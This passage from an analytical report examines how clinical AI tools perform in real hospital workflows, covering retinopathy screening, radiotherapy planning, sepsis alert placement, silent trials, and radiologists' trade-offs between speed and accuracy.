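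Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025) later tested the claim about appointments in *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*. They alternated AI and human graders weekly for 32 weeks at a Thai community hospital. In the AI weeks, the software flagged 201 of 645 patients. A retinal specialist agreed with 129 of those flags, and 115 of those 129 patients (89%) went to their referral. In the other weeks, staff flagged 175 of 730 patients but referred only 11 on the day, of whom 8 went. Staff gave the other 164 later appointments with a visiting ophthalmologist, and 116 were examined. The researchers recorded no system failures.

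Eleven same-day referrals are too few for a reliable comparison of attendance rates. The more informative result is that 48 patients with a suspicious photograph never had the later examination. A drawback of the AI weeks was that the specialist disagreed with 72 flags, about one for every nine patients screened. The main outcomes were detection, agreement and attendance, so the study does not establish whether nurses saved any time.

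A trial in Rwanda supports the idea that faster results help patients attend referrals. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of patients attended when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for human grading. But based on the Thai fieldwork, an immediate referral helps only if the patient needs it and can make the trip.

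### Radiotherapy plans in Toronto

Radiotherapy for prostate cancer must deliver a high dose to the prostate while sparing the bladder and rectum. A radiation therapist designs a plan for each patient, and a radiation oncologist decides whether to use it. At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, Chris McIntosh, Tom Purdie and colleagues built software that produces these plans and trained it on the plans of 99 earlier patients. For each new patient, the software uses thousands of scan features to find the most similar earlier patients, then infers a plan from theirs.

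The group published its test in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a statement from the hospital network, describes the design. Oncologists compared a machine-made plan with a human-made plan for each of 100 patients, without knowing which was which. Half of the patients had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. The other half were about to start, and the oncologist's choice determined their treatment.

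Oncologists chose the machine's plan in 83% of comparisons in the simulated phase and 61% in the live phase. The share of machine plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Study shows physicians’ reluctance to use machine-learning for prostate cancer treatment planning*.

With about 50 patients in each phase, the size of the drop is uncertain, and a rough calculation gives a range of 5 to 39 percentage points. The phases also involved different patients, so the stakes may not explain the whole difference, and the researchers could not fully account for it. In an interview for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie said that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the one that looked more like their past treatments. They could do this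 without knowing who had made a plan, because they could see how it distributed the dose.

The software cut median planning time from 118 hours to 47. That saving could not influence the oncologists' choices because both plans already existed when they compared them, so the 61% reflects only quality and familiarity. Nobody asked the oncologists whether they would accept a plan they liked slightly less to start treatment three days earlier.

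After the study, Princess Margaret began using machine-made plans for most of its prostate cancer patients, which suggests that a tool can spread even if its preference rate is modest. Purdie attributed this to doctors not having to change how they worked, since the plans appeared in the planning system they already used, with the measurements they were used to seeing. Building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. These accounts come from the hospital and the developers, and McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, the company that makes the planning system.

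A newer study, *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, identifies efficiency as the main advantage of automated planning tools. Software that learns from human plans may imitate them rather than improve on them, but it produces plans faster. Time savings may therefore be the strongest reason to adopt these tools in radiotherapy planning once quality is roughly equal.

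### Why approval can overpredict use

A clinician who approves a tool in a test is not responsible for what happens to a patient. In practice, colleagues are likely to understand if a familiar treatment goes badly, but the clinician may have to defend choosing an unfamiliar one. Purdie said that "nothing is on the line" in retrospective tests and regarded their results as an upper limit on what to expect from real use.

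Laboratory tests also leave out much of the effort of using a tool. An oncologist comparing two finished treatment plans in a test does not have to open a separate program to find one of them. A nurse who hears about instant eye results does not have to calm a crowded waiting room while the photographs upload. There is a similar gap between the time ambient scribes save in simulations and in trials.

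Opinions can also mislead in the other direction, as Developer 19 suggested to Guhan and colleagues. Princess Margaret's oncologists became more willing to use machine-made plans over the years, so even the 61% from the live phase was not a reliable forecast.

### Testing fit in stages

Developers can look for these problems in stages, each exposing more patients and staff to the tool than the last. In a simulation, clinicians use the tool on past or invented cases. A silent trial runs the tool on live patients but hides its output. In a small live pilot, a few clinicians use it on real patients. An early live evaluation is a planned study of such use, with outcomes chosen in advance. The table applies these stages to the failures in Thailand and Toronto, and to two others that small studies tend to miss.

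| Failure | Simulation | Silent trial | Small live pilot | Early live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs too poor to grade | Only if the cases include them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow uploads | No | Yes, if it runs over the clinic's own connection | Yes | Yes |
| Patients unable to make an unplanned trip | No | No | Yes, if someone follows them up | Yes, if the study follows them up |
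| Doctors preferring familiar plans for real patients | No | No | Yes, if someone records their choices | Yes |
| A serious error in one patient in 1,000 | Unlikely | Possibly, with enough patients | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Use that fades after a year | No | No | No | Only if it lasts that long |

Simulation is cheap and puts no patient at risk. It can show that clinicians misread a screen, disagree with the output or take longer to check it than to do the task themselves. But a developer chooses the cases, and if the images are clean and the records complete, the simulation misses failures caused by dirty cameras and missing data. Princess Margaret's first phase was a careful simulation with real cases and blinded doctors, and it still produced the 83%.

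A silent trial tests a model on whatever cases the hospital's systems deliver, rather than on chosen cases. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, for a model that predicts how long a child will stay. The model made a prediction for all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services from January to June 2024. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays month by month to see whether performance held up over time. Hiding the predictions matters because staff who expect a child to leave on Friday may prepare for a Friday discharge and make the prediction come true.

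An English project did the same with chest X-rays. The hospital trust used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents that the NHS requires, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Radiologists never saw the output, so it could not delay care or cause automation bias, but the trial also could not show whether automation bias would appear once they did.

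The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking during the silent phase how often data are missing, how long the output takes and how often the model cannot handle a patient. In Thailand, those checks would have revealed the rejected photographs and slow uploads before any patient made an unnecessary journey. But they would have missed nurses retaking and editing photographs, which nurses do only when they see a rejection. In Toronto, a silent trial would have missed the drop to 61%.

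Hospitals have no standard way of running silent trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review led by Lana Tikhomirov found that methods and measures varied widely and that some trials relied on measures with no clinical use. No formal guidelines exist yet, but an international group called Project CANAIRI is developing them. When a vendor advertises that its product passed a silent trial, hospitals should therefore ask what the trial measured.

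A live pilot is the first time anyone acts on the tool's output, so it needs a safeguard. In the Thai accuracy study, retinal specialists also checked every image the software read. A pilot can reveal workarounds, ignored results and tasks that fall to people nobody consulted. It can make the tool look better than it is, because the first users are often volunteers and the developers are on hand to fix problems. A short pilot can also make a tool look worse than it is. Princess Margaret needed more than two years to win over its staff, and a pilot of a few weeks would have recorded their early doubts.

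Clinic pilots can also be too small to reveal rare harms. If an error harms one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 645 patients, the number in the AI weeks at the Thai community hospital, has only about a 48% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁵).

Researchers have a common checklist for early live evaluation, DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* after consulting 151 experts from 18 countries. Its 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI, cover usefulness at small scale, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Human factors are the ways a tool and its users affect each other's performance. Researchers have to describe the intended users and the tool's planned place in the care pathway, according to the checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma,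 Are we reporting well?* Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to the early phases of drug testing, when researchers study safety before testing on a large scale whether the drug works.

DECIDE-AI is a guide to reporting and does not prescribe a study design. A team can complete every item and still have a tool that nurses dislike, although readers of the report should be able to see that. The experts dropped two proposed items on health economics, which many of them considered a separate kind of evaluation, so a hospital needs other evidence to judge whether the tool is worth its price. The guideline also covers only systems that support decisions, so a team testing an ambient scribe would have to adapt its items.

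Even a good early evaluation is usually too small to show whether patients live longer or keep their sight. Showing that takes a larger comparative trial, preferably randomised. Early evaluations help researchers avoid running such a trial on software that fails to read a fifth of the photographs it receives.

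## Where in the process should an AI output appear, and who should receive it?

A hospital can send the same sepsis warning to the bedside nurse, a pharmacist, or a nurse in an office several miles away. The choice determines who has to stop work to deal with the warning and what that person can do about it. Hospitals faced similar choices for decades before they had machine learning, when simpler programs reminded doctors about drug doses and overdue tests.

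### The five rights

In a 2009 guidebook on medication safety, Jerome Osheroff and colleagues summed up placement as the "five rights" of clinical decision support (systems that give clinicians advice about a particular patient). These are the right information, person, format, channel and point in the workflow. The name copies a rule that nurses learn for giving medicines: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

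| Right | The choice | Options for a sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the output contains and which action it offers | A risk score; the words "high risk of sepsis"; a suggestion to order blood cultures and antibiotics |
| Person | Who receives it | Bedside nurse; doctor; pharmacist; specialist team elsewhere |
| Format | Whether it interrupts | A window the user must close before continuing; a coloured mark in a patient list |
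| Channel | Which software or device carries it | EHR; separate web page; phone call |
| Point in the workflow | When it arrives | On arrival in the emergency department; when the doctor opens the ordering screen; at shift handover |

These choices constrain one another. A suggestion to start antibiotics is little use to a nurse who cannot prescribe them, unless the nurse can quickly reach someone who can. An early warning leaves more time to act but rests on fewer test results, so it is wrong more often. A later warning is more reliable but may arrive after the doctor has started treatment. A hospital can use the five rights as a checklist, but not to determine which option is best.

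### What trials of older systems found

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) is the best-known attempt to answer that question. It reviewed 70 randomised trials published by 2003, with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. The reviewers recorded which of 15 features each system had and whether it significantly improved clinical practice, which 68% of the systems did.

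In one review, 75% of the systems succeeded when clinicians received the advice automatically, and none succeeded when clinicians had to look for it. Three other features independently predicted success: recommending an action instead of only describing the patient, giving the advice at the time and place of the decision, and using a computer to produce it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 succeeded. The review's example of a recommendation is "high risk of coronary artery disease" followed by advice to start a particular drug. Without that advice, the phrase only describes the patient.

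Kawamoto and colleagues concluded that a system must minimise the effort of receiving its advice and acting on it. Other changes, such as stronger wording, more specific recommendations, references to the literature, and involving local clinicians in development, made little difference. The finding about local clinicians is in some tension with the case for needs assessment, but their involvement may matter most when a team is choosing which problem to solve, which happens before a trial of the finished system begins.

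The difference between 75% and none is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 37 to 84 percentage points, which suggests that few systems relied on clinicians to seek advice. The review measured whether care improved, which is different from whether clinicians used the system or saved time.

That distinction helps explain why some tools that clinicians must open themselves are now popular. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant that a European university hospital put inside its EHR. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, mostly to find information or to summarise and draft text. They already had to do these jobs, so they had a reason to open the assistant, whereas a doctor who does not suspect sepsis has no reason to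 open a sepsis calculator. Automatic delivery therefore probably matters more for warnings than for tools that take over a chore. Yuksel reports use, not quality of care, so the results do not contradict the 2005 finding.

A larger review, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), contradicted it. The review analysed 162 randomised trials, 58% of which showed better care or better health. Neither automatic delivery nor delivery at the time of care predicted success. Systems that showed their advice inside charting or ordering software had about a third the odds of success of other systems, whereas integrated systems had done better than stand-alone ones in the earlier review.

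One possible reason is that automatic delivery had become normal, leaving too few other systems for comparison. In a later review of 55 studies, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022), 52 of the systems gave advice at the moment of need. Roshanov and colleagues offer another explanation, alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many unhelpful ones. A reminder that worked well in 1995 may have been the only one on the screen, but by 2010 it might have been one of dozens. Studies that the reviewers cite found that clinicians overrode as many as 96% of alerts, most commonly because of fatigue from alerts that were irrelevant, trivial or repeated.

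Hospitals can make alerts harder to dismiss so that doctors override fewer of them. In the 2013 review, systems that required a reason for overriding the advice had about 11 times the odds of success, though the confidence interval is very wide (2 to 64). But alerts that are hard to dismiss can also delay treatment. In one trial, an alert warned doctors who were about to combine the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding more likely. To continue, a doctor had to certify that the patient had one particular kind of pneumonia or phone the pharmacist. Doctors dropped 57% of these orders, compared with 13% in a control group where pharmacists phoned the doctors instead. The researchers stopped the trial because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

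Even well-placed advice tends to change care only modestly. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites an analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8 percentage points. Low use is probably part of the reason. Kouri and colleagues estimated that clinicians used these systems on 34% of the occasions when they could have, though only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported use. Use was higher where the team had checked beforehand that the needed patient data were available and reliable, and where it had addressed other barriers to the change it wanted.

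### Six ways to place a warning

Most of these trials tested fixed rules. Warnings based on prediction models are newer, and hospitals have placed them very differently, but comparing their results is not a reliable test of placement. Of the six warnings discussed here, five concern sepsis and one covers deterioration in general. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

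The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is often cited as a failure. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation in 2021 based on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts during 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, so about one in 38 patients with an alert might have benefited. The evaluation compared stored scores with patients' records, so it does not show how staff responded to alerts or whether patients did better.

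Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that an earlier alert at Duke University Hospital for patients who were getting worse had caused a lot of alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. For its new system, Sepsis Watch, the team therefore sent warnings to rapid response nurses, who go to any patient in the hospital whose condition suddenly worsens, instead of to the emergency department's staff.

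These nurses move around and often have to stop for an emergency, so the team designed the screen for tablets and phones. A nurse goes through the list of patients and phones the emergency doctor about each one who meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk. The patient moves to a treatment list only if the doctor agrees. That list tracks the steps due within three and six hours, and the emergency staff still do all the tests and treatment. In the first design, nurses could "snooze" a patient, which hid them for 12 hours. The team replaced this with lists that kept every patient visible.

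The load on the nurses was moderate. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports daily averages of 14 patients who met the criteria and 7 at high risk, in a department that sees about 200 people a day. It also credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with treatment guidelines, but the compliance figures it quotes date from before the launch. Sendak and colleagues describe the implementation and a plan to evaluate it, so their report does not establish a benefit to patients.

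Johns Hopkins sends warnings from its TREWS system to the clinicians treating the patient, who record their assessment on a page the system provides. In five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient encounters, or about 7%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, and 73% within three hours, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. That is a very high response rate for decision support. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

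At UC San Diego, a system called COMPOSER sends sepsis warnings to nurses in two emergency departments, who decide whether to tell the doctor. The nurses reported doing so in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared the periods before and after the launch. Compliance with the recommended set of sepsis treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 points.

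Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sends alerts from its Advance Alert Monitor to nurses at a remote centre instead of to ward staff. The system estimates the risk that a patient will soon need intensive care or die. The remote nurses review each alert and contact the hospital's own rapid response nurse if they are concerned. Kaiser introduced the system in 19 hospitals one after another, so Escobar and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, could compare patients who reached the alert threshold with similar patients in hospitals where it was not yet running. About 8% of hospital stays reached the threshold. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the relative risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running.

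Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The second version was more accurate than the first at every site, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning in the next 12 hours.

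| System | Who receives the warning | Alert load and response | Reported outcome | Study design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | Clinicians, as each hospital decides | Alerts in 18% of hospital stays; response not measured | Not measured | Outside evaluation of past records |
| Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurse, who phones the emergency doctor | About 14 patients a day with sepsis criteria and 7 at high risk; a call about each is part of the design | Evaluation still planned in 2020 | Description of the implementation |
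| TREWS | Clinicians treating the patient | Alerts in 7% of encounters; 89% evaluated | Deaths 3.3 points lower after prompt action | Prospective cohort, not randomised |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Nurse told the doctor in about 55% of cases | Sepsis deaths 1.9 points lower | Before and after launch, two departments |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse, then the hospital's rapid response nurse | Alerts in 8% of hospital stays; remote nurses review each one | Risk of death 16% lower in relative terms | Staggered introduction, 19 hospitals |
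| Epic, version 2 | Clinicians, as each hospital decides | 21 to 35 alerts per case within 12 hours; response not measured | Not measured | Live scores at four health systems |

### How much of the difference comes from placement?

Studies report good results for systems that send warnings to a chosen person with a defined next step, but not for the system that became widely known as a failure. These systems differ in much more than placement, though, and none of the studies compared two recipients for the same model.

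Accuracy could explain much of the contrast. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while only about one in eight of the patients flagged by the first Epic model had it. People are more likely to respond to alerts that are often right. Placement can also affect accuracy. In one hospital, the TREWS team followed clinicians' advice and delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ damage, which probably also made the alerts more precise.

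The studies also measured accuracy differently. The 38% comes from the judgement of clinicians who had just seen the alert, while the Michigan figure comes from an analysis of records. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's own, more favourable analysis was not wrong, but defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, a definition his team considered imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

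Measured accuracy also depends on which predictions are counted. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites an evaluation in which the first Epic model scored 87% for telling high-risk patients from others. The score fell to 53%, close to guessing, when the evaluators counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. This may be partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's own suspicion of sepsis raised the patient's risk score. Such a warning can be correct but reach the doctor too late to change anything, and an accuracy measure that ignores timing will not show this.

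Counting patients instead of alerts also makes a tool look better. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 13% to 26% of patients who crossed the alert threshold developed sepsis during their stay. But the model recalculates every 15 minutes, and only 3% to 5% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Many validations report only the per-patient figure, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That figure suits a watch list that a team reviews once a day, while the per-prediction figure suits a pager that goes off at every prediction above the threshold.

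The favourable mortality results come from studies with weaker designs than a randomised trial. Patients whose TREWS alerts got a quick response may have been in better-staffed departments or had illness that was easier to recognise. In San Diego, other changes in care between the two periods could account for some of the improvement. Kaiser's staggered introduction is a stronger design because hospitals without the system served as a comparison, but hospitals or periods could still have differed in ways the researchers did not adjust for. All three organisations were also evaluating their own systems. In the 2013 review, the odds of a positive result were about four times higher when the developers ran the trial, which could reflect bias or better knowledge of how to install the system.

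*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. The researchers assigned 598 patients to usual sepsis care or to usual care plus a warning flag in the EHR and a notification to the department's pharmacist. Patients in the second group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under usual care, and staff did not give more antibiotics or fluids overall.

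The flag in the 2019 trial probably came from the first Epic model, since Wong and colleagues report that MetroHealth used that model for its live alerts until it switched to the second. If so, a model that performed badly in Michigan did some good when its warning reached a pharmacist who could get the drug ready. However, the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together at a single centre, so it cannot show that the pharmacist made the difference.

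A randomised trial in Thailand also favoured an alert. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% with standard care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured effects on care. A broader analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts than without. Together, these results make it likely that sepsis warnings can help. But they provide little evidence about where to place the warnings, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a January 2026 review, did not pool its studies because their designs, settings and outcomes varied too much.

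The study of the second Epic model came close to isolating the effect of accuracy, because all four health systems replaced the first model with the second and changed nothing else about how the alerts worked. At a sensitivity of 60%, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. But Wong and colleagues did not study whether staff answered more of the alerts or whether fewer patients died, so we don't know how much the better accuracy mattered to clinicians and patients.

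A model can depend on the work around it. The second Epic model does not give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour, before a result was available, so the model could not have helped those patients. Faster blood tests might let the model help more patients than further training would.

### Putting a person between the model and the ward

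Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. To separate true alarms from false ones, they suggest team huddles or a bedside check by a nurse. Similarly, at Duke and Kaiser, nurses from outside the ward review the alerts first.

Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are real. If they all go to ward doctors, the doctors are interrupted 100 times and find sepsis one time in five. Suppose instead that a remote nurse reviews the alerts first, dismissing 60 of the 80 false alarms and, by mistake, one real case. The doctors then get 39 calls, about half of them real. If each review takes five minutes, the nurse spends more than eight hours reviewing. If each alert would have taken a doctor three minutes, the doctors save about three hours.

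In total, the hospital uses more staff time than before. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because reading alerts is the nurse's job, whereas alerts interrupt a doctor's other work, and because doctors are more likely to take a call seriously if half the calls are right. The drawbacks are the nurse's salary and the one case that never reached the ward. A small hospital with two alerts a day could not justify its own remote team, but Kaiser could spread the cost over many hospitals.

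Wherever an AI warning appears, someone has to spend time on it, and its placement decides who. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that hospitals often add alerts without removing any work, so clinicians have to check the data behind a risk score, acknowledge the alert and explain why they disagree, even when the patient's condition is already obvious. The article is an opinion piece, but its central point follows from how net time saved is calculated, since the time spent handling an alert must be subtracted from any time it saves.

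### Before, alongside or after the clinician's own reading

Clinicians normally examine the same images or signals that an AI tool interprets, so there is also a choice about when the AI's output should appear. The AI can go first and sort the cases or mark the findings. Its output can appear alongside the clinician's own work, as the survival chart did on the heart-pump team's slides. It can also come afterwards as a check, as in the English hospitals where staff were to open the AI reading only after finishing their own. Breast screening programmes have tried AI in more than one of these positions.

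Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared using AI from the start with using it afterwards. They asked eight professionals to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of patients' brain activity and other signals. The number of arousals helps doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea, but marking them by hand is slow, and experts often disagree, particularly if they work at different institutions.

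Each participant worked through about 12 hours of recordings. They marked some by hand and some with the AI's help, either from the start or as a quality check after their own marking. The AI came in two forms. The "black box" gave only its marks, while the "white box" also showed its confidence in them and which signals had influenced them.

Most participants preferred to have the AI from the start. Using it afterwards gave more accurate counts but took longer, because the reader has to do the whole count by hand and then review it. A reader who starts with the AI's marks can delete the wrong ones and add any that are missing. Checking afterwards cannot save the reader time, although it could save a laboratory time if it replaced a second human reader.

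The preference is weak evidence that clinicians will give up some accuracy for speed. Only eight people took part, and they were stating preferences in a study, with no patient's diagnosis depending on it. But they also overwhelmingly favoured the white box, so they were willing to spend longer to see why the AI had made a mark. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

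Kraft and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing participants' marks with the same clinical standard that had supplied the AI's training data. By that standard, the AI alone and experts working with it both outperformed unaided experts. Some of the experts' improvement may therefore reflect a shift toward one clinic's habits. Institutions in this field disagree, so another clinic might count fewer of those changes as corrections.

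There is still good reason to expect that a person who looks before seeing the AI's output will catch more. A reader who starts with the AI's marks tends to look where the marks are and give less attention to events the software missed. The developers of the sleep tool reduced this risk by setting it to miss few events and leaving the scorers to remove false ones. A 2021 experiment cited by Kraft and colleagues found that people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions unless the screen design made them think for themselves. Asking for the clinician's own answer first is one way to do that, and it takes as much time as the quality check.

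A sleep laboratory could start with the AI for most recordings and reserve the slower order for those where a few more or fewer arousals would change the diagnosis. The first pass would identify those recordings, and a second scorer who had not seen the AI's marks could then read them. The laboratory would spend the extra time only where it might alter treatment, but it would need enough scorers to keep one of them from seeing the first result.

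## Given the choice, do clinicians prefer speed or accuracy?

The preference for speed over more accurate counts came from only eight sleep scorers. Asking a larger group directly would not help much, because nearly everyone would say that speed and accuracy both matter. Researchers therefore use discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products. A radiologist might have to choose between a faster tool and one that finds more disease. Because such choices force trade-offs, researchers can estimate how much weight people give each feature.

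### How choices become weights

Each question presents two invented products with the same features at different levels, and often lets respondents choose neither. Suppose 100 radiologists compare two tools that are identical except for speed, and 73 choose the faster one. The odds in its favour are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the higher speed has a weight 1 point above the lower speed. An even split would give a difference of 0, meaning that speed did not affect the choice.

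In practice several features change at once, so researchers use a statistical model, usually some form of logit, to find the weights that best fit all the choices together. Adding up the weights of a product's features gives its score, V. The model then predicts the share of people who would choose product A over product B:

share choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The result is a share because the model treats each choice as the product's score plus a random element for everything the researchers did not measure. If price is a feature, dividing another feature's weight by the weight of one euro gives how much people would pay for that feature. If time is a feature, dividing by the weight of one minute gives how much time they would give up for it.

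### What German radiologists chose

The best evidence that time can outweigh accuracy comes from Germany. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) analysed the choices of 114 radiologists, whom they recruited through the country's two main radiology associations between September 2020 and March 2021. Each radiologist answered ten questions, choosing one of two tools or neither. The tools differed in five features:

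| Feature | Levels | Gap between best and worst weight | Share of all gaps, without price | Share of all gaps, with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 10%, 30% or 50% faster | 0.83 | 38% | 26% |
| Application | Marking lesions on CT and MRI scans; shortening MRI scans; sorting mammograms | 0.69 | 32% | 22% |
| Quality | Finds what the radiologist would find; also finds what the radiologist would miss | 0.48 | 22% | 15% |
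| Provider | Scanner manufacturer; imaging software company; AI start-up | 0.18 | 8% | 6% |
| Price | €3, €6 or €9 per examination | 0.96 | – | 31% |

The fourth column gives the relative importance that von Wedel and Hagist published, 38% for time and 22% for quality, which leaves out price. The last column adds price, using their own price weight. Price then ranks first, and time still ranks above quality.

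Based on the same weights, radiologists would pay about €5.16 more per examination for a tool that was 50% faster instead of 10% faster, and about €3.01 more for better quality. For comparison, German statutory insurance paid an average of €65 for a CT scan and €117 for an MRI scan.

The payment system may explain part of this. Insurers pay German outpatient practices by volume, so a practice can earn more by reading faster but gets little or nothing extra for finding more lesions. About three-quarters of the sample worked in outpatient care, and 58% were self-employed in a practice. Von Wedel and Hagist suspect that radiologists would give quality more weight if insurers paid for it. They found no significant difference between outpatient and hospital radiologists, but the sample included only 29 people from hospitals, so they could easily have missed one.

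But money is probably not the whole explanation. Shortening MRI scans was the least popular application, even though it would let a practice scan more patients on an expensive machine. Technicians run the scanners, and the radiologists preferred tools that helped with their own work. They wrote an average of 43 reports a day, so they had reason to want faster reading no matter how their practices were paid.

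### A worked choice

Two hypothetical tools have the same provider, application and price. Tool A makes diagnosis 50% faster and finds only what the radiologist would find. Tool B makes it 10% faster and also finds abnormalities the radiologist would miss. The published weights for time are 0.395 for 50% faster, 0.039 for 30% and −0.434 for 10%. For quality, they are 0.242 for "better" and −0.242 for "same". The weights within a feature add up to zero, so a negative weight means a level is less attractive than the feature's average.

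Score of tool A = 0.395 − 0.242 = 0.153

Score of tool B = −0.434 + 0.242 = −0.192

Share choosing A = e^0.153 ÷ (e^0.153 + e^−0.192) = 0.59

Among radiologists who would choose one of the two tools, about 59% would choose the faster one and 41% the more accurate one. The published standard errors give a rough range of 52% to 65% for the share choosing the faster tool, so the preference for speed in this sample is real but modest.

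If tool A were only 30% faster, its score would fall to −0.203, level with tool B's. If tool A stayed at 50% and tool B rose to 30%, tool B, the more accurate tool, would win by 53 to 47. A 20-percentage-point gain in speed is therefore worth about as much as better quality, or a little less, and the faster tool wins only when the difference in speed is larger than that.

The ranking therefore also depends on the levels the researchers offered. Time ranked above quality because its levels ran from 10% to 50%. If its only levels had been 30% and 50%, with the same weights, the gap for time would have been 0.36 and quality would have ranked higher. Relative importance describes a feature over a particular range, so the claim that time matters more than quality is incomplete unless it gives the amounts of both.

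### The option that radiologists refused

An early version of the German experiment had a third level of quality, "worse". When von Wedel and Hagist tested the questions on the five radiologists they had consulted as experts, the radiologists avoided every tool with that level, whatever else it offered. The researchers sensibly removed it, because a feature that determines every choice hides what people think of the others. As a result, none of the 114 respondents could choose a tool that was faster but less accurate than they were. Their preference for a large time saving over extra accuracy was therefore shown only for tools that at least matched their own accuracy.

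An Australian experiment kept the option that the German one dropped. *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* (Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 82 professionals involved in planning radiotherapy, mostly radiation therapists and medical physicists, about hypothetical software that outlined healthy organs on a scan so that the treatment could avoid them. The software could be less precise than a person, equally precise or more precise, and it could add 30 minutes of planning time per patient, change nothing, or save 30 or 60 minutes. It also varied in whether it worked without human sign-off, explained its reasoning and was part of the existing software.

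Above the floor, the results look similar to the German ones. Compared with a tool that matched manual precision and saved no time, better precision had a weight of 1.15, saving 30 minutes had a weight of 1.16, and saving 60 minutes had a weight of 1.63. Someone with these average weights would value better precision and saving half an hour about equally, and would choose saving an hour over better precision about 62% of the time.

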